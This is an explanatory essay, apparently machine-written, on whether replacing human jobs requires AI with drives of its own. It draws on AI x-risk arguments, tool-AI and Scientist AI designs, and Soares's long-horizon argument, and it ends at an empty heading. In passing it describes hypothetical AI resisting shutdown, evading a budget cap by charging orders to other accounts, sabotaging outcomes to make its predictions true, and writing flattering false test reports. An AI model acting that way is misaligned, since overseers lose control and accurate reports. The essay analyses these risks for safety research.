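# Does automating human jobs require AI with drives of its own, and would firms and governments want such AI?

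## What is being asked, and what would count as a drive?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended automation to desk work such as bookkeeping, programming and answering customers. An AI system might take over somebody's whole job in broadly two ways. In the first, it carries out tasks as they come in and does nothing when there are none. In the second, the job requires something closer to ambition, where the system keeps working towards a goal whether or not anyone has asked it to that day, and may also try to get better at achieving it. A drive is a tendency of this second kind, which persists across tasks and does not come from the instructions of the moment.

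Does AI need drives to do people's jobs? And would the firms, governments and rulers who pay for AI want systems with drives, if they had the choice? These questions can have different answers. Some buyers might prefer AI with drives even if no job requires it, in the hope that it tries harder. Or some jobs might require drives, and buyers might keep human staff in them because they don't trust AI that has drives.

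### Why the answer matters

A well-known argument that AI could end in catastrophe depends on what useful AI will be like. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, laid the argument out in order to pick holes in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). Her outline has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it tends to bring about a certain outcome across varied circumstances.
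2. The outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that is both useful and safe, or how to make sure that a trained system ends up with the goal its makers had in mind.
3. Systems like that will take the future out of human hands, either fast, through some leap in ability, or slowly, by piling up money and influence.

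Grace lists three reasons people give for the first step: goal-directed behaviour is worth money, training may produce goal-directed systems by accident, and a somewhat goal-directed system may come under pressure to become more so. The questions about jobs and buyers concern the first reason.

Grace's main complaint is that "goal-directed" may change its meaning between the first step and the second. The second step works well for a coherent agent, a system whose choices all fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could bring about a slightly better outcome, which is close to everything. A buyer only wants to hand over an objective and have the machine work out the steps, so that no person has to keep deciding what to ask for next. Grace thinks that much of this could be done by what she calls weak pseudo-agents, systems well short of coherent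 agency that make an outcome much more likely without seeking new routes to it or making themselves more consistent.

The later outline on her group's wiki, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, is more careful at the first step. It requires only that "at least some" superhuman systems be goal-directed, and it counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. Humans pass that test despite their inconsistencies. The same page gives horses as an example of useful creatures that are weakly agentic without being zealous, and suggests that a horse which zealously optimised for something would be worth less to its owner. That seems right, but horses are an odd example for a question about drives, because they have plenty of them. They get hungry, shy at plastic bags and prefer to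 be with other horses. They are evidence that people can profitably use a creature with mild drives of its own, but not that the work could be done without any.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar gap later in the argument. He works from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which has six premises: powerful agentic AI will become feasible by 2070; there will be strong incentives to build it; aligned versions (roughly, versions that want what people want them to want) will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; this will scale up until humanity has lost all control; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad then separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to conflate: that power would help an agent achieve a wide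 range of goals, that many agents will in fact pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He illustrates the differences with his own finances. Money would serve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Which sense of goal-directedness the market rewards therefore matters a great deal. If ordinary commerce favours systems that seek control, the incentive premise and the power-seeking premise support each other, and the danger grows with every sale. If it favours only goal-directedness in the weaker sense, the argument needs another explanation for how control-seeking systems would arise, such as an accident of training or an unusual buyer who wants them.

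### A ladder of five rungs

It helps to break "goal-directed" into grades and ask of each duty in a job which grade it calls for.

1. **Answering a question.** The system gives an answer or a plan, and a person does the acting. The usual name for this is tool AI.
2. **Carrying out a task.** The system takes the steps itself, by a route that is mostly known in advance, and then it stops.
3. **Pursuing an assigned goal over obstacles.** A user or employer names the end and leaves the means open. When the first attempt fails the system tries something else. The person who set the goal can change it or take it back.
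4. **Keeping a goal of its own across tasks.** Some end outlasts every assignment and affects how the system handles the next one.
5. **Acting unasked to become more capable, consistent or powerful.** The system looks for resources, influence or improvements to itself although nobody has told it to.

Drives first appear at the fourth rung. A system on the first three rungs has none, however clever it is, and the fifth rung involves the particular drives that the catastrophe argument is about. In ordinary technical use, an "agent" is any system that takes a series of actions and adjusts to what happens, so an agent may or may not have drives.

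An assigned goal differs from a drive in that the system drops it when the person in charge withdraws it. Persistence is not enough to tell the two apart, because an instruction such as "keep the cold store below minus 18" can stand for a decade and still be an assignment.

The content of a goal also doesn't show which rung a system is on. Grace imagines a range of devices that all keep a room at 68 degrees. The simplest is a plain thermostat, a more sophisticated one also works the windows sensibly, and the most extreme upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to control the temperature. People disagree about whether an assigned goal tends to push a capable system towards that extreme, since money, information and staying switched on are instrumental goals, meaning they are useful for achieving almost any other goal.

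A system could also be able to climb to a higher rung without doing so. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the properties that Carlsmith's argument assumes in a dangerous system. Besides advanced ability, these are "agentic planning", which is making and carrying out plans towards objectives using a model of the world, and "strategic awareness", which means that the model represents fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power would bring about. A system could have both and still be on the third rung. Like any competent employee, it would know that controlling the company's bank account would make its assignment easier, but it would leave the account alone.

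The ladder also simplifies by treating agency as a single dimension. Grace suspects that the consistency of a system's evaluations and its tendency to modify itself are different dimensions, and that calling both "more agentic" hides this. Human behavior supports her view, since many people keep one aim for decades without showing any interest in self-improvement.

### Three uses of "want"

Arguments about drives go wrong most often over the word "want", which has at least three uses.

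In the first use, it describes behaviour from the outside. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player could work through the program line by line, or in principle trace the physics of the circuits, but with the best machines of the day neither was practical, even for their designers. The player could still predict the move by assuming that the machine had certain information and certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and asking which move would be most rational. Dennett thought it pointless to worry about whether the computer *really* had desires, because ascribing them is a method of prediction and the only test is whether the predictions are correct.

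Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, uses the word similarly and gives a sharper test. A system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people would start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares adds that they could say this without claiming anything about the blender's inner states.

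The second use refers to a mechanism inside the system that produces the behaviour. Philosophers have faced the same distinction in the human case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that the most widely held theory treats a desire as a disposition to act. In its crudest form, the theory implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, so its defenders usually amend it to say that desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* will bring it about. Like Soares's obstacles, this amendment rules out a mere habit. Timothy Schroeder's rival theory identifies desire with a mechanism, the one that drives reward-based learning in the brain. It has the strange consequence that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires.

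The mechanism matters for AI because a description based on outside behavior is only as reliable as the range of situations it covers. Suppose two programs reorder steel every time stock falls below ten tonnes. One follows a fixed rule. The other searches for whatever action keeps the factory running, and so far that has been reordering steel. For two years their records are identical, so an observer with only the records could not tell them apart. Then the price of steel triples, and the first program places its usual order while the second starts contacting scrap dealers.

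The third use refers to a felt desire, one that involves longing or pleasure. Some philosophers think that only this counts as desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson holds that desiring anything requires consciousness. Whether an AI system could have such feelings matters for its welfare, but the outside description and the inner mechanism are enough to address the two questions about jobs and buyers. If a firm's purchasing software diverts money to enlarge its own budget, the firm loses the same amount whether or not the software feels anything.

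### How such systems are put together

Reinforcement learning is one way an AI system could acquire a drive. The system tries something, a human judge or an automatic check scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system never receives the score as an instruction, but a model that scored well by closing customer complaints quickly may develop a lasting tendency to close complaints, which no customer asked for. It could just as well develop some other habit that happened to earn the same scores.

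The other piece is the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. The scaffold gives it tools (a browser, an email account, the company's ordering system), memory, and a loop in which to act. At each turn, the software shows the model the goal and the latest results, runs the action the model proposes, and repeats. A goal can therefore persist in something as ordinary as a text file. If the file contains the words "get the castings here by the 14th", and the software shows it to the model at every turn, the model and scaffold together will keep pursuing that goal despite obstacles. They stop if the file is deleted. Anyone who claims that "the AI" has or lacks a drive should specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its scaffold.

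### Tasks, jobs and a purchasing manager

Automating a task is also different from replacing a worker. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), economists have so far looked at AI mostly as a tool that firms build into production. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) reject an assumption that often goes with this view, that software takes over tasks one at a time while the occupation survives to coordinate whatever is left. In their example, software closes a firm's monthly books at 80 per cent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one human reviewer can catch the remaining errors of fifty such systems. The firm will then abolish the bookkeeper's post and hire a few people to deal with exceptions, rather than keep its bookkeepers for the remaining fifth of the tasks.

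On their account, software moves from doing a task to doing a job when it receives a goal instead of a task, chooses its own tools, keeps track of where it is over many steps and delivers finished work with no human in between. All of that fits on the third rung. The definition doesn't require the software to have an end that outlasts the assignment, and their own example of a goal, reviewing a lease for unusual indemnity clauses and drafting the changes, could pass for a task.

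The same caution applies to estimates of what full replacement would be worth. RAND, the American research organisation, compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace workers completely, and found that the Agent World economy would be three times larger by 2045. That scenario assumes safe and aligned systems, which RAND itself describes as unproven. A gain that large would be a strong reason to build autonomous systems, but it would be a reason to build systems with drives only if replacing workers requires drives. In *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, AI Impacts likewise expects that "preference-seeking" systems will often be commercially desirable compared with tool AI, but the page is a one-sentence stub with nothing on how strong the preferences would have to be.

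A purchasing manager at a water pump manufacturer is a useful example. She matches invoices, follows up with suppliers, renegotiates contracts, and occasionally notices a coming shortage that nobody asked her about.

Matching invoices belongs on the second rung. She compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, approves the ones that match and flags the rest. Software that only marked for her whether an invoice looked right would be on the first rung.

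She reaches the third when she chases suppliers. The castings are nine days late and the foundry isn't answering email. She phones, learns that her contact has left, finds his replacement, and pays to have half the order sent by air. The firm set the goal of getting the castings by a certain date and let her decide how to meet it.

Renegotiating a contract is also on the third rung, though it is harder because the obstacle is a person with aims of his own. The firm wants a lower price, but not if it ruins a supplier it will need next winter, and a good manager knows this without being told. Gupta and Kumar rate negotiation and exception handling as duties that an AI agent can cover less completely. They based these ratings on their own judgement, which they applied by searching job descriptions for words like "negotiate" and "emergency", and not on any observed failure. Some of a human manager's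 skill probably comes from caring how the firm does. It is harder to say whether an AI system would need to care, or would only need more detailed instructions.

The job description includes no fifth-rung behavior, although human managers do a fair amount of it. Employers like some of it, such as taking an evening course in data analysis, and resent the rest, such as campaigning to bring the warehouse under the purchasing department.

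In the remaining example, the shortage, she reads in April that the only factory making a certain rubber seal, in another country, is to close. She works out that the pump line will run out of seals in August and tells the production director without being asked. This looks like the fourth rung, because she has a goal of her own, that pumps should get made, and carries it from one task to the next. But the same warning could come from a lower rung. If the firm had told a system to keep the line supplied, watching for closures would be a means to an assigned goal. If it had told the system to check the trade news against the stock list every morning, the warning would be the output of a routine task. One way to tell these apart is to move the system to payroll and cancel the old assignment. A system on the second or third rung then stops tracking seals, while one with a drive to keep the pumps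 coming goes on reading the trade news and may look for ways to use the payroll budget to secure the rubber supply.

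## Could a system without drives do a whole job?

If a system stops tracking seals when the firm moves it to payroll, it has no drive to keep the firm supplied with pumps. Could such a system do the rest of the purchasing manager's work? Researchers have proposed at least six designs for capable AI without drives. The designs differ mainly in how much they leave for people to do.

### Showing the plan instead of carrying it out

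Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. He compares two programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well.

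His example is Google Maps. The user supplies the goal by typing in a destination. The software scores the possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it proposes two plans, killing everybody and curing every disease. If the AI only displays the plans, a person can reject the first.

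Karnofsky distinguished a tool from what other writers called an oracle. They usually pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box and answering questions because it had to, whereas a tool has no wishes that confinement could frustrate. He complained that the literature assumed advanced AI would be an agent without arguing for it, and that one much-cited paper even included goals in its definition of AI. The closest he found to a reply was Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Karnofsky thought this vague, since ordinary software already does powerful searches and shows people the results.

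Karnofsky is convincing about searches over data that the software already has, but a job usually requires more data than that. His tool treats its data as fixed and recommends collecting more if that would help. If some kinds of data collection went well, people could later let the tool do them without approval.

In the case of the late castings, the tool would display "phone the foundry and ask who has taken over the account", and a person would have to make the call. That person would also have to keep deciding what to ask the tool next, the chore Grace thinks buyers want to hand over.

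The firm can remove the person by letting the software make the decision. The firm then has an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but it hasn't given the software a drive. The parameter still comes from the firm and stops applying when the task ends. So Gwern could be right, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools will lose to agents, but that wouldn't show that agents need drives.

Karnofsky also thought that people should by default expect advanced AI to work as a tool, which now looks wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the world is demanding and building agents with goals.

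### Acting by reflex

Grace's weak pseudo-agent can act without a person operating it. She imagines a system made of a huge number of "if X then Y" rules, which map the current state of a body and the room to the body's next movement. If the body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. The designer supplies the goal by choosing rules that usually lead to a tidy house, and the system itself contains no representation of tidiness. Grace expects that something like this could reliably tidy a house or run a person's social media presence.

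Grace also expects the system to stay as it is, because everything it does comes from one of its rules, and no rule makes it see a sock on the floor and think that it could tidy more consistently. It may be wildly inconsistent, but an inconsistency only causes change in a system that has some process for finding and fixing it. She allows one exception, where the designer has included reflexes that steer the system's thoughts towards changing itself. The argument seems sound for systems that only follow rules like these.

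She concedes that nothing in the system searches for ways to get a tidy house, so it won't find unusual new ones and may not keep working toward a tidy house in unfamiliar conditions. If a sofa blocks the doorway and no rule covers that, the robot may keep walking into it.

Writing the rules by hand would also be hopeless for most jobs. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a late order can combine in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, or about a million. Most combinations don't need their own rule, but nobody knows in advance which ones do. Machine learning can produce the responses from examples instead. Grace guessed in 2022 that the AI systems of the time were closer to her bundle of reflexes than to a maximiser, though she added that those weren't the systems people worried about.

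She extends the idea to much more capable systems, which behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers didn't give them that pattern of behaviour. This case is less secure than the house robot, because a system that makes strategic plans does search for ways to reach a goal, and someone has to explain why it would search only among the acceptable ones.

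### Dividing the work, the worker or the time

A firm that finds one narrow system too limited can buy many. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its picture of advanced AI, called comprehensive AI services, on this idea. A customer gives a service a task and materials, and the service returns the finished work. By default, it aims only to complete the task. People supply the goals, and models that predict what people would approve of help fill in what they left unsaid. The products on offer can include agents. On this view, general intelligence belongs to the collection of services as a whole, because the collection includes services that develop whatever service is missing.

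Drexler's model case is translation, which takes a text in one language and produces a text in another. A translation system could be far better than any human translator and draw on broad knowledge of the world while its task stays narrow. Software translating a contract with a foreign foundry may need knowledge of how foundries work, but it can use that knowledge without trying to run one. Pressure to perform better needn't push the system beyond its task either, because gathering money or influence for later is wasted effort if the aim is a good translation at low cost.

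Another proposal, *decomposing agency*, puts a worker's goals, planning, knowledge and action in separate parts, rather than dividing the work among services. At the pump manufacturer, the goals part could be a page written by the production director: castings by the 14th, no more than £4,000 for extra freight, nothing that would bankrupt a supplier. The knowledge part answers questions about foundries. The planning part uses the page and those answers to make a plan. The action part carries out one approved step at a time. If the director rewrites the page at lunchtime, the plans made that afternoon follow the new version.

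LawZero similarly analyzes agency in terms of affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Each is a matter of degree, and LawZero wants to limit the first two while raising the third.

Calling a component a "planner" proves little about what the trained network inside it does. A planner trained on thousands of purchasing records may have learned a lasting bias towards the cheapest supplier. That bias would be a goal inside the planner, where the director can't edit it.

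Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes a planner that looks only one day ahead. Each day it takes new instructions and the current state of affairs and produces that day's actions. Whoever writes the instructions supplies the goal. A two-year scheme to win control of the warehouse would bring no benefit by the end of the day, so the planner has no reason to start one.

Limiting a planner to today means limiting the results it counts as well as the steps it takes. A planner that chose only today's actions but judged them by their results next year could gain by influencing tomorrow's instructions. But a planner that ignores later results might, when told to get a lower price today, bully a foundry that the firm will need in January. Somebody has to account for that need in today's instructions, using a long-term plan kept in a manager's head or in a file.

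### The Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest version of the mathematical argument for its safety. The design centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It answers the user's question without being given a goal. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05.

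The design is meant to keep goals out at two points in training. One is the text that the Predictor learns from. Today's language models learn by imitating human writing, and Bengio thinks this is how they pick up human drives such as self-preservation. For the Scientist AI, developers would relabel nearly all text as a record of who said what, where and when. They would enter only things like measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. The Predictor would then have to explain why someone wrote a sentence, and the sentence being true is only one possible explanation. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even if a great many people wrote that the Earth is flat, the model needn't conclude that it is, because a group with false beliefs would explain the same writing and fit everything else known about the planet.

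The way a Predictor is rewarded also matters. LawZero imagines a footballer playing for Brazil who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the match. To avoid teaching a Predictor to make its own predictions come true, training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for anything its answers bring about. Developers may not even choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after release.

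Ordinary software around the Predictor then decides which predictions to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain recipe would yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing that number, the software checks how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. The likelihood is 30 per cent, so the software withholds the prediction.

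Bengio and colleagues also give an upper limit on the probability that training turns out a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would still raise the odds of some serious harm past a set threshold with the safeguard in place. In simplified notation:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The Predictors that training might start from can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

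LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that *R* should be tiny because a complicated harm would need many wrong answers that all fit together, which hardly ever happens by chance. It argues that *C* should be modest because nothing in the training signal points towards harm. Nobody has measured either number in a trained Predictor, and the paper acknowledges that its case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee.

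A Predictor only estimates probabilities, but software can use those estimates to choose and take actions, such as buying castings. The user supplies the goal, and the software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve it safely, for example the probability that phoning the foundry today will safely get the castings delivered by the 14th. The software then takes the action with the best estimate. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that building such a system is the next stage of his programme. He wants to train the part that picks actions together with the part that checks them, because a capable picker trained separately could learn which bad proposals the checker fails to reject.

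The published theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor or several Predictors working together. Automating a purchasing department would require such agents, and probably several Predictors as well.

So far the results are mathematical. In the interview Bengio agreed that the plan was to build a rough early version, and said the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing power from NVIDIA, which it called essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. The experiment LawZero lists among its research tests whether existing language models can notice that someone has disturbed their internal activity, which is a separate question. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* doubts that the approach will succeed, and predicts the same kinds of alignment failure as with agents.

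### Building the purchasing manager

Suppose that the pump manufacturer nevertheless assembles its purchasing department from parts like these.

Matching invoices takes nothing more than reflexes, with one rule for invoices that agree with the paperwork and another for those that don't.

Chasing the castings takes a service with an assigned goal, which starts work when the due date passes. The planner reads the director's page and proposes phoning the foundry, buying elsewhere or paying for air freight. A predictor estimates how likely each option is to succeed, other software checks the cost against the freight limit, and the action part phones the foundry. If the contact has left, the planner receives that information and the cycle repeats. The department persists because this loop runs until the castings arrive or the director cancels the order. These obstacles are fairly ordinary, though,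 and it is disputed whether long and unfamiliar work requires something closer to wanting.

Renegotiating the contract is harder because it takes months, and a planner that starts afresh each morning has no stake in the promises it made earlier. It can still keep them if it has the contract and the day's instructions, just as a new human buyer honours her predecessor's promises because the firm made them and the contract records them. The software also has to judge how far to push. It can use the predictor to estimate how likely the foundry is to close within a year if its price falls by 8 per cent. If the instructions leave out the foundry's survival, the software may well secure that price cut and put the foundry out of business.

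Noticing the coming shortage of seals is the hardest duty to cover. An invoice, a missed date or an expiring contract starts the other work, but in April nothing on the manager's desk concerned seals. A tool does nothing until someone asks it a question, and the reflex system has no rule about factory closures abroad. The day planner is carrying out other instructions. The Predictor might give an excellent estimate of the chance that seals run out in August, but someone would have to think of asking for it.

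The simplest remedy is to have the software check the parts list every morning and estimate how likely each item is to run out within six months. That would catch the seals but miss problems unrelated to parts, such as a new regulation on the coating inside the pumps. The firm could broaden the daily check to cover anything that might damage pump production this year and that nobody is dealing with. A capable general model could produce a long list every day, but most of it would be useless. Something would then have to rank the list, and that requires a much fuller account of what matters to the firm than a freight limit provides.

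Even this doesn't require a drive, since the questions stop when somebody deletes the schedule. But the assignment has to be broad enough to replace the manager's own interest in the firm, which makes it riskier than a narrow one. A planner ordered to prevent anything that might damage production, and given the power to act on that order, could find reasons to interfere almost anywhere.

The firm can avoid most of that risk by limiting this part of the system to reporting. The human manager also only reported, telling the production director and leaving the decision to him. Karnofsky's display step fits this part of the job best.

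### Did general-purpose models overtake the services picture?

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one kind of model can translate, write code, answer medical questions and make conversation. A single model could fill every role in the purchasing department, so dividing the work into services seems like a formality.

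He addressed the problem himself after GPT-4 appeared. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but he accepted that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he believed people would probably develop them.

But he kept the central claim. A general model makes specialised services easier to provide, because developers can fit it to a role with extra training or a written prompt. It can also learn a great deal about the world without acting in it. On this view, language models are evidence that a system can have broad abilities without having broad purposes.

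That answers the objection about need, but the services picture loses a safeguard. A specialised invoice matcher can't negotiate, whatever happens to it. A general model that matches invoices could negotiate if given different text. Drexler himself found it worrying that a model able to imitate many human characters could readily imitate a dangerous one. Many of the services in his original picture stayed within bounds because they lacked the ability to exceed them. General models have that ability, so training and instructions have to restrain them.

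### Can driveless parts make a driven whole?

A company can pursue profit for a century even if many of its employees don't much care about it. Similarly, a purchasing department made up of driveless AI services might, as a whole, behave as if it had a drive.

Suppose the pump manufacturer runs three services. One forecasts shortages, another buys stock to cover the forecast, and the third sets next year's purchasing budget from what the department spent this year. Each finishes its task and stops. But the forecasts tend to overestimate shortages, so the department buys too much. This raises the next budget, which pays for still more stock. Five years later the firm is renting a second warehouse, though nobody decided it needed one. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and denies that they make a system equivalent to an agent with a will. He also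 says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

The growth in stock looks like a drive from the outside. The firm can get a better idea of whether it is one by putting an obstacle in its way, as in Soares's blender test. If the director caps the budget and the buying levels off, the department was only caught in a loop. If orders start to appear on the maintenance department's account, something in the assembly is finding ways around the cap.

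No engineer has to write that search. Suppose the firm tries several versions of the buying service each quarter and keeps the one with the fewest stoppages. A version that happens to charge orders to other departments will do well under the cap, so the firm keeps it. Over enough quarters, this selection has the same effect as the search. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of feedback in training their Predictor, but keeping whatever works is ordinary good management, and a purchasing director would need a strong reason to stop.

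The extra stock didn't benefit the firm, so none of this is evidence that purchasing needs a drive. It does mean that the firm could miss a drive if it inspected the services one at a time. It would have to run the payroll test on the whole department, by cancelling the assignment and checking that the orders stop on every account.

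## Does success at long and unfamiliar tasks require wanting something?

The purchasing department built from parts without drives could cope with late castings because people have seen late castings before. Now suppose the firm gives an AI system a harder task. The factory that made the rubber seal has closed, no other supplier makes one that fits, and the system has eighteen months to start producing a pump that works without that seal. It will have to choose a material, commission prototypes, find out why they leak, satisfy a regulator and rearrange the assembly line. Nobody at the firm has done this before, so they can't list what will go wrong.

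Nate Soares thinks that a system able to do this sort of work will want things. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he observed that the AI of 2023 was bad at long projects, such as original engineering or a series of novels full of foreshadowing. It also showed little sign of desire, and he claimed that these were "more-or-less the same fact". His argument has four steps:

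1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. No system can write out a plan that covers all of them beforehand, so it has to work out its responses as it goes.
3. Those responses have to keep leading back to the same target. A system that went after something new at every obstacle wouldn't reliably arrive anywhere.
4. A system whose responses do that already wants the target, in Soares's behaviourist sense.

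Soares defends the second step in an earlier comment that another reader quoted in the discussion. If someone wrote out the whole seal project in advance, and each of twelve rounds of tests could have five results, the plan would need 5<sup>12</sup> branches, or about 244 million. Some of those results would also require rethinking why seals leak, and the planner would have to do that thinking even for results that never occur. It is far less work to write "run the test and work out what the result means", but then the plan contains a reasoner. Similarly, a chess program can't list its winning moves before the game starts, because the right moves depend on the opponent's.

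The fourth step only applies Soares's definition of wanting, and he admits that the whole connection seems almost tautological. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. By his definition, a chess program already wants checkmate a little, because it gets there however its opponent plays.

### The arithmetic of repair

A simple calculation shows why long tasks favour systems that keep returning to the target. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected slip ruins the project. The chance of success is

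0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the system notices and repairs nine slips in ten. It makes as many mistakes as before, but only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good:

0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90

With 1,000 steps and the same rate of repair, the chance of success falls to 37 per cent, and the system would have to repair 99 slips in 100 to bring it back to 90 per cent. Real projects are messier, since many slips do little harm and one wrong belief about why a prototype leaks can spoil twenty steps in a row. But success still depends more on repair as tasks get longer.

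A system could reach the same 90 per cent without repairing any mistakes if it got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time. That might be the cheaper method for invoices. It would help less with the seal, where many of the setbacks come from outside and careful work can't prevent them. For example, the regulator may change its leak test.

Repair doesn't always involve anything that people would call wanting. The software that carries files across the internet resends each lost packet until the receiving machine confirms its arrival. But it handles only one kind of error, and in only one way. The seal project will produce kinds of error that nobody listed, and to notice them the system has to compare the state of the project with its goal, so something in the system has to represent that goal. Grace's bundle of reflexes, which contains no representation of a tidy house, would probably fail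 here.

That representation could still be a sentence in the scaffold's text file, such as "a pump that holds pressure without the old seal, ready by next October." A system that checks every prototype against that sentence can correct its errors as well as one that wants the pump. If the firm drops the product in the ninth month and the system stops work, the system was pursuing an assigned goal, however persistently it had worked until then.

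Soares doubts that it would stop. He argues that once a system can remove almost any obstacle, the people trying to shut it down are just another obstacle. His argument also relies on the claim that the target a system pursues needn't be the one its makers trained it towards or asked for, which he says he supports with even less argument. His example is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want good food, warmth and admiring friends. When people invented contraception, it became obvious that they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

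If training had given the seal system a similar mix of wants, they would persist after the project was cancelled, and the system would have drives. But the need to repair errors during a long task doesn't make that likely. A system whose target is whatever the production director currently wants would treat the cancellation as new information about that target and stop.

### Supplying the target afresh

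Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made a similar objection in the comments. A system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. His proposed test, like the payroll test, is to ask the system about Y instead and see whether it still steers towards X. If it doesn't, it was only good at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

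A reply in the same discussion deals with the 244 million branches by having the firm ask again each time something happens, which doesn't seem importantly different from asking once. Soares had already argued in an earlier comment that a system which takes in observations as they arrive and proposes one action at a time is dangerous in the same way as an agent, and that calling it an oracle only reassures people. He is right about the system as a whole, and a firm shouldn't feel safer because its software phrases everything as an answer. But Christiano's point still holds, because a new prompt still changes what the system pursues. Christiano thinks that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. In his view, Soares's argument is persuasive mostly because it switches between two meanings of "want", one of which the user controls.

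Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described how developers might train a system for a six-month project without teaching it to want the result. A person reviews one hour of its actions at a time and rates how well they seem to serve the project. The system never receives a score for the project's outcome, so if it comes to want anything, it is more likely to want a good rating for the hour than a successful project. Greenblatt accepts that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results. But training on final results is expensive even when they take two hours to arrive, let alone six months.

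His scheme might replace a long-term want with a short-term one. A system that wanted each hour's work to look good might write confident test reports about a leaking seal. It would have little reason to plot over several months, but if it still wanted good ratings after moving from the seal project to payroll, that want would count as a drive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that much of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. He was willing to say that a language model with a suitable prompt and scaffold wants things, and that future systems would want them more. He treated whether people can see and change those wants as a separate question. Users at the time could set the goal in the prompt and read the model's written reasoning, and he agreed that humanity would be in a fairly good position if people could still do both as systems improved. His research concerned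 what happens if the written text stops accurately reflecting the model's reasoning.

Greenblatt gave more weight to where the persistence came from. In the agents of 2023, it came from the scaffold, which engineers had built and could understand, while the model, which nobody fully understood, supplied one step at a time. He added that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers have since relied on such training much more, so his description is less reassuring, but it still refutes the claim that long-term success *has* to come from a want inside the model.

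Some participants tried to turn the dispute into a bet. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* gave a 70 per cent chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85 per cent confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another commenter replied that "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement and that nobody knew how to measure it. The deadline has passed, but a contest between novels could test only the quality of the writing, not how tool-like the systems were.

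### Choosing what to look at and learn from

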